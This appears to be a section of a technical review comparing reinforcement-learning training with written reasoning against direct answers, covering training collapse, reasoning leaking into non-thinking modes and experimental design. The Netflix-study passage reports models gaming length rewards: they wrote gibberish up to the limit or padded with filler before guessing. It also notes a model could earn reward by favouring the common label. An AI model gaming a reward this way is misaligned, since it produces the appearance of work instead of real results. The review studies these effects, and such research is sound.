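Scoring the answer exactly raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points, averaged over two seeds. Randomness in the final answer was evidently a minor problem compared with randomness in the chain. The log-probability reward did worse under sampling because it teaches the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer. The model learns this because a chain that leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.001 gets a reward of −6.9.

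The logarithm is useful for long reference answers such as proofs. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the probability of the whole answer is about $10^{-30}$, too small to be a useful reward, while its logarithm is −69. But when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on proofs, the chain of thought disappeared. Llama's chains shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the model then predicted the reference proofs exactly as well as a model trained with supervised fine-tuning without reasoning.

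Before training, shorter chains were associated with higher log-probabilities, which explains why the chains initially shrank but not why they never recovered, as they did on short-answer problems. Adding a KL penalty or a penalty on short chains preserved the reasoning but lowered performance. The researchers suggest that a long answer may give the model room to reason internally while writing it, or that long chains need more training. To support the second explanation, they cite an earlier experiment that ran about ten times as long and eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

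### Experiments with image questions

*To Think or Not To Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on questions about images, keeping the learning rate, KL weight and other settings the same for every method. In the thinking runs, the model wrote its reasoning and then its answer, and received one reward for correctness and another for the right format. In the direct runs, it received a reward only if its whole output matched the reference answer exactly, so any output that included reasoning scored zero.

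| Test | Model | Thinking | Direct | Answer first, then reasoning | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | 2B | 70.4 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 77.0 |
| CVBench (spatial) | 7B | 80.4 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| PuzzleVQA | 2B | 52.5 | 70.9 | 64.7 | 75.5 |
| PuzzleVQA | 7B | 66.6 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| MathVista | 2B | 44.9 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| MathVista | 7B | 64.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 64.7 |
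| MathVision | 2B | 16.5 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| MathVision | 7B | 21.7 | 18.1 | 21.7 | 21.1 |

Direct training was much faster, taking 139 minutes for the 2-billion-parameter model on the spatial task, compared with 599 minutes with thinking. Accuracy depended on the task and the model. Reasoning did not help with counting objects or judging distances, and the small model's reasoning was mostly trivial text that did not contribute to its answer. On mathematics, the larger model did better with thinking, especially on word problems, where it scored 68.3% with thinking and 56.5% without.

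Li and colleagues also trained models to answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation couldn't affect the answer but the output was still long. On the spatial and puzzle tasks, the small model learned faster and scored higher this way than with ordinary thinking, but scored lower than with direct training. They conclude that reasoning before the answer can slow learning. The extra tokens may explain the remaining gap. GRPO divides each rollout's update by its length, so an answer followed by 100 tokens of explanation gets far less weight than an answer on its own.

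Direct training could have scored higher partly because thinking models sometimes reach a correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one during the test. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the thinking-trained models an empty reasoning block at test time, which makes them answer immediately. Their scores on the spatial and puzzle tasks rose but stayed far below those of the directly trained models. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage of direct training partly to better learning during training and partly to avoiding overthinking at test time.

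In the last arrangement, the model could either reason about each question or answer it directly. Every run began with a mixture of the two and settled on one for the whole task. On mathematics, the small model settled on direct answers and the larger one on reasoning.

Other image experiments gave similar results. In image classification, the small model averaged 84.4% over eleven datasets with direct training and 81.3% with thinking. Direct training did better on nine of the datasets, tied on one and did worse on one. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) found that long reasoning made models worse at recognizing fine-grained visual categories, both in training and at test time.

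These results concern accuracy and speed, not stability. The direct runs' rewards rose faster, but Li and colleagues did not repeat runs across seeds or continue them until some collapsed. They also measured how far training moved the small model's weights. On the mathematics data, direct training moved them further than training with thinking did (0.73 against 0.42 in the image-processing part, on the paper's scale), so a short output doesn't guarantee small updates.

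### Non-thinking modes that still reason

The GEPO experiments from the last section come closer to measuring stability because Zhang and colleagues report both the best and the final score of each run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking and non-thinking modes with five algorithms, without policy lag or a KL penalty. The only algorithm not yet introduced, BNPO, rescales right-or-wrong rewards with a fitted probability distribution. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

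| Algorithm | Thinking, best | Thinking, final | Non-thinking, best | Non-thinking, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 | 19.0 | 39.4 | 25.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.5 | 13.5 | 36.1 | 0.0 |
| GSPO | 44.6 | 24.3 | 40.0 | 20.6 |
| BNPO | 42.6 | 0.0 | 36.2 | 0.1 |
| GEPO | 44.9 | 41.4 | 43.7 | 41.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking destabilises training unless something controls it. GRPO lost 25 points with thinking and 14 without, which fits that conclusion. But Dr. GRPO fell to zero without thinking and kept about a third of its best score with it. GSPO lost about half its score in both modes, BNPO lost everything in both, and GEPO lost little in either. The average loss was 24.1 points with thinking and 21.5 without. In the runs with a lag of up to 64 updates and a KL penalty, it was 4.8 points with thinking and 5.5 without. Differences this small and inconsistent, from what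 appear to be single runs, don't support a general rule. In the same appendix, Zhang and colleagues also attribute the late falls in non-thinking mode to poor exploration.

The length limit distorts the comparison further. Both modes had a limit of 2,048 tokens per output, which is short for a thinking model. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 21.5 in thinking mode and 33.2 in non-thinking mode. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, its thinking score was 35.5. In thinking mode, the model therefore spent part of its training learning to finish within the limit, and much of its gain may have come from that.

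The non-thinking runs had the opposite problem, because they allowed the model to reason. In Qwen3's non-thinking mode, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, so the model begins its reply as if it had finished thinking. It can still write any number of reasoning steps in the reply.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that reinforcement learning encourages this. They trained three Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode with GRPO and tested them on 90 AIME problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its average output grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common. Before this training, it solved 74% of the problems in thinking mode.

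A longer output could mean that the model had learned a new way to reason. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took the change that training had made to the weights and multiplied it:

$$W=W_0+c\,\Delta W$$

where $W_0$ is the original set of weights, ΔW the change and c a number above 1. Exaggerating the change brought accuracy up to 72%, close to the original thinking mode but never above it. At c = 3, 51% of the outputs contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, even though no block was open and the original model had never written it in this mode. The researchers tried the values of c on the same 90 problems, so the 72% is somewhat optimistic.

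They also identified a small part of the model's internal activity, eight dimensions in each layer, that separates its two modes. Resetting that part to the original model's values removed 75% of the accuracy gain. Finally, they found that among rollouts for the same problem, those with higher advantages looked more like the model's thinking mode, so each update pushed the model toward that mode.

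These runs are therefore poor evidence about direct answers. They compare a model that reasons at length from the start with one that learns to do so again during training. The same applies to the GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode in *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). In all three, the reward collapsed late in training as the "average wait count", probably the number of times the model wrote "wait", rose above 100. The paper describes the outputs as overlong and repetitive.

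In the main results, which use each run's best checkpoint, GRPO lengthened this model's average output from 3,506 to 13,373 tokens. The paper prints identical figures for DAPO, so one entry is probably a copying error, but output grew similarly with GSPO and in a smaller model. Cao and colleagues prevented the collapse with a method that starts several rollouts from shared text and gives each shared passage the average advantage of the rollouts that contain it. The collapses show that switching to a non-thinking prompt does not prevent instability, but the paper reports no matching set of repeated runs in thinking mode, so we can't tell which mode is less stable.

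### When a model gives up reasoning

Some models move towards direct answers without being told to. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, a Netflix study, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge, with a yes or no, whether search queries and generated replies met the company's guidelines. They measured results with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives both labels equal weight.

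On one task, judging whether queries were sensitive, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.805 with reasoning and 0.748 without reasoning before training. GRPO lowered the score with reasoning to 0.749, almost the same as without it, and the model's outputs became much shorter after about 70 steps. The researchers report each run's best checkpoint on validation data, so the decline is unlikely to be due only to a bad final step.

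They tried three ways of paying the model to keep reasoning:

| Reward for length | F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 0.749 | 170 |
| Longer is always better | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Penalty for falling short of 1,000 tokens | 0.760 | 990 |
| Bonus for length up to 1,000 tokens, correct answers only | 0.851 | 980 |

Rewarding length alone produced gibberish up to the length limit. Penalising outputs shorter than 1,000 tokens produced coherent filler followed by a guess. The reward that worked added 0.0002 per token for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so the model gained nothing by padding a wrong answer. At 980 tokens the bonus is about 0.2, a fifth of the reward for being right.

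Dong, Gupta and colleagues attribute the collapse to the subjective nature of the tasks and to Qwen's tendency to reason as if solving a mathematics problem. Mistral-7B, which is weaker at mathematics, improved under ordinary GRPO on all four tasks, from 0.724 to 0.765 on the sensitive queries. But Qwen also improved on one of the four, so its mathematical reasoning can't fully explain the collapse. GRPO's tendency to favour short correct answers also explains little, because Dr. GRPO removes that tendency and still scored only 0.758.

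The yes/no format may matter more than subjectivity. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time. A random guess between yes and no is right half the time, so sound reasoning is only 1.8 times as likely to earn the reward. With 1,000 possible answers, it would be 900 times as likely. A small answer set therefore makes direct answers easy to learn, but it also makes a correct answer weaker evidence that reasoning helped. The reward also counted correct labels rather than measuring macro-F1, so the model could earn more reward by favouring the more common label even as its macro-F1 fell.

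The softmax trap can make a model abandon reasoning too early. If u is the probability that it reasons before answering, and $q_R$ and $q_D$ are its current success rates with and without reasoning, the expected push on the choice between them is

$$u(1-u)(q_R-q_D)$$

If direct answers improve faster at first, the model shifts towards them, even if reasoning would eventually have done better. Once only 5% of rollouts contain reasoning, two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain none, so reasoning gets little further training.

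The small image model's mathematics run may be an example. When the model could choose between thinking and answering directly, it settled on direct answers and scored slightly higher on MathVista than it did under any fixed arrangement. On the harder MathVision problems it scored 13.2%, compared with 16.5% for the same model trained to think.

A drop in output length is harmless if accuracy doesn't fall. In the image-classification runs, outputs shortened abruptly while the reward rose, and training on direct answers later confirmed that the reasoning had been unnecessary. In the one-problem experiment from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, where answers without reasoning earned a high reward, outputs shortened first and accuracy on other problems fell afterwards. The paper recommends watching output length during training as an early sign of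 trouble. The reward rises in both cases, so the reward curve alone can't distinguish them. A developer can distinguish them by testing the model on held-out problems that need several steps, and by training a second model on direct answers to see how well it performs.

A model can also keep writing its reasoning but stop improving it. *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA* (Li, Pang and Yu, 2026) tested this by combining a model's reasoning from before training with its answers from after training, and the reverse.

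| Reasoning | Answer | Reward on expert questions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 0.184 | 55.0% |
| After training | Before training | 0.185 | 62.6% |
| Before training | After training | 0.215 | 62.5% |
| After training | After training | 0.218 | 64.2% |

On open-ended expert questions, nearly all of the gain came from writing better answers, and the new model's reasoning barely helped the old model. On mathematics, the new reasoning helped a lot. The paper calls reasoning the decisive part of that gain, but having the new model write answers from the old model's reasoning helped almost as much. As a remedy, the paper trains the model in two stages. In the first stage, the update ignores the answer tokens, so the model can increase its reward only by reasoning better. The two-stage training improved both the reasoning and the answers on several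 sets of general questions.

### Stability against reach

Direct answers limit what a model can solve. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do little computation if it writes only a three-digit answer to a long calculation. Reinforcement learning can make a right answer more likely only if the network can compute it. In the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, Llama reached 42.7% on MATH with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and 14.4% after supervised training on bare answers. They did not train a direct-answer model by reinforcement learning, but its exact update would differ from the supervised one only in how it weights the problems, so reinforcement learning seems unlikely to improve much on 14.4%.

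A run that rises to 43% and then collapses can still be more useful than one that stays at 14%, because developers save checkpoints during training and can use the best one. In the GEPO comparison, all five algorithms reached a higher best score with thinking than without it. The collapse still wasted computation and made it harder to know when to stop training.

Training with reasoning can also be stable. *InftyThink+* (2026) repeated a training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model three times with identical settings. The reward rose steadily each time, with small differences in speed and final level. The accuracy curves were much smoother on MATH-500 than on the small AIME tests.

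Short, structured reasoning may give up less than a bare answer does. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) trained models on questions about what other people believe and will do. Models that had to state a short rule before answering scored 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for models that reasoned freely, and the gap was consistent across three seeds. The outputs averaged 25 and 52 tokens, so noise from output length could hardly explain the gap. The required format probably helped by leaving the model fewer ways to go wrong.

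Training a model to mix long reasoning with direct answers can also be unstable. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) attributes this instability to the very different lengths of the outputs. Its method first fine-tunes the model on both modes. During reinforcement learning, it then protects the exploration of long chains and adjusts the gradients for length. The researchers tested it on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics.

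### What a fair test would need

Differences other than the presence of reasoning also affect these comparisons. A short length limit cuts off thinking outputs but not direct answers. Tasks vary in how much reasoning they need, as recognising a car model and solving a word problem do. Li and colleagues also used different rewards, giving thinking models credit for correct formatting and requiring an exact match from direct-answer models. Even identical settings can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits direct answers may be too high for long chains of reasoning.

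A controlled test could use a task in which the number of steps and the number of possible answers can be changed separately. For example, the model could add n numbers and give the remainder after dividing the total by m. Raising n makes the calculation longer, and raising m makes the answer harder to guess. The same starting model would then go through four kinds of training.

| Training | What it would isolate |
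|---|---|
| Direct answer, exact gradient | Learning without sampling noise |
| Direct answer, sampled | The effect of sampling alone |
| Answer first, then reasoning | The effect of extra tokens that can't help |
| Reasoning first, then answer | The benefit and cost of depending on the chain |

In the direct runs, the software should allow only valid answers, so that the model can't write out any reasoning. In the reasoning runs, the length limit should be high enough that almost no outputs reach it. The experimenters should tune the learning rate separately for each kind of training, with the same budget. The sampler and trainer should use identical arithmetic, because a mismatch harms long outputs more than short ones. If the arithmetic does differ, the experimenters should at least report the mismatch.

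If noise from long outputs causes collapse, runs that answer first and reason afterwards should fail about as often as runs that reason first. If only the reasoning-first runs fail, the problem is exploring reasoning chains that the answer depends on. If both kinds of run become stable once sampling and training use matching arithmetic, the cause was numerical.

The number of repeats matters most. Suppose three reasoning runs collapse and three direct runs don't. If the method made no difference and three of the six runs were going to collapse anyway, all three would still be in the same group one time in ten. To detect a fall in the collapse rate from 60% to 20% at least 80% of the time, the experimenters would need about 23 runs of each kind, which is practical with a small model and short arithmetic problems. They should define collapse in advance, train every run well past its peak, and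 report the best score, final score and pass@k for each seed.
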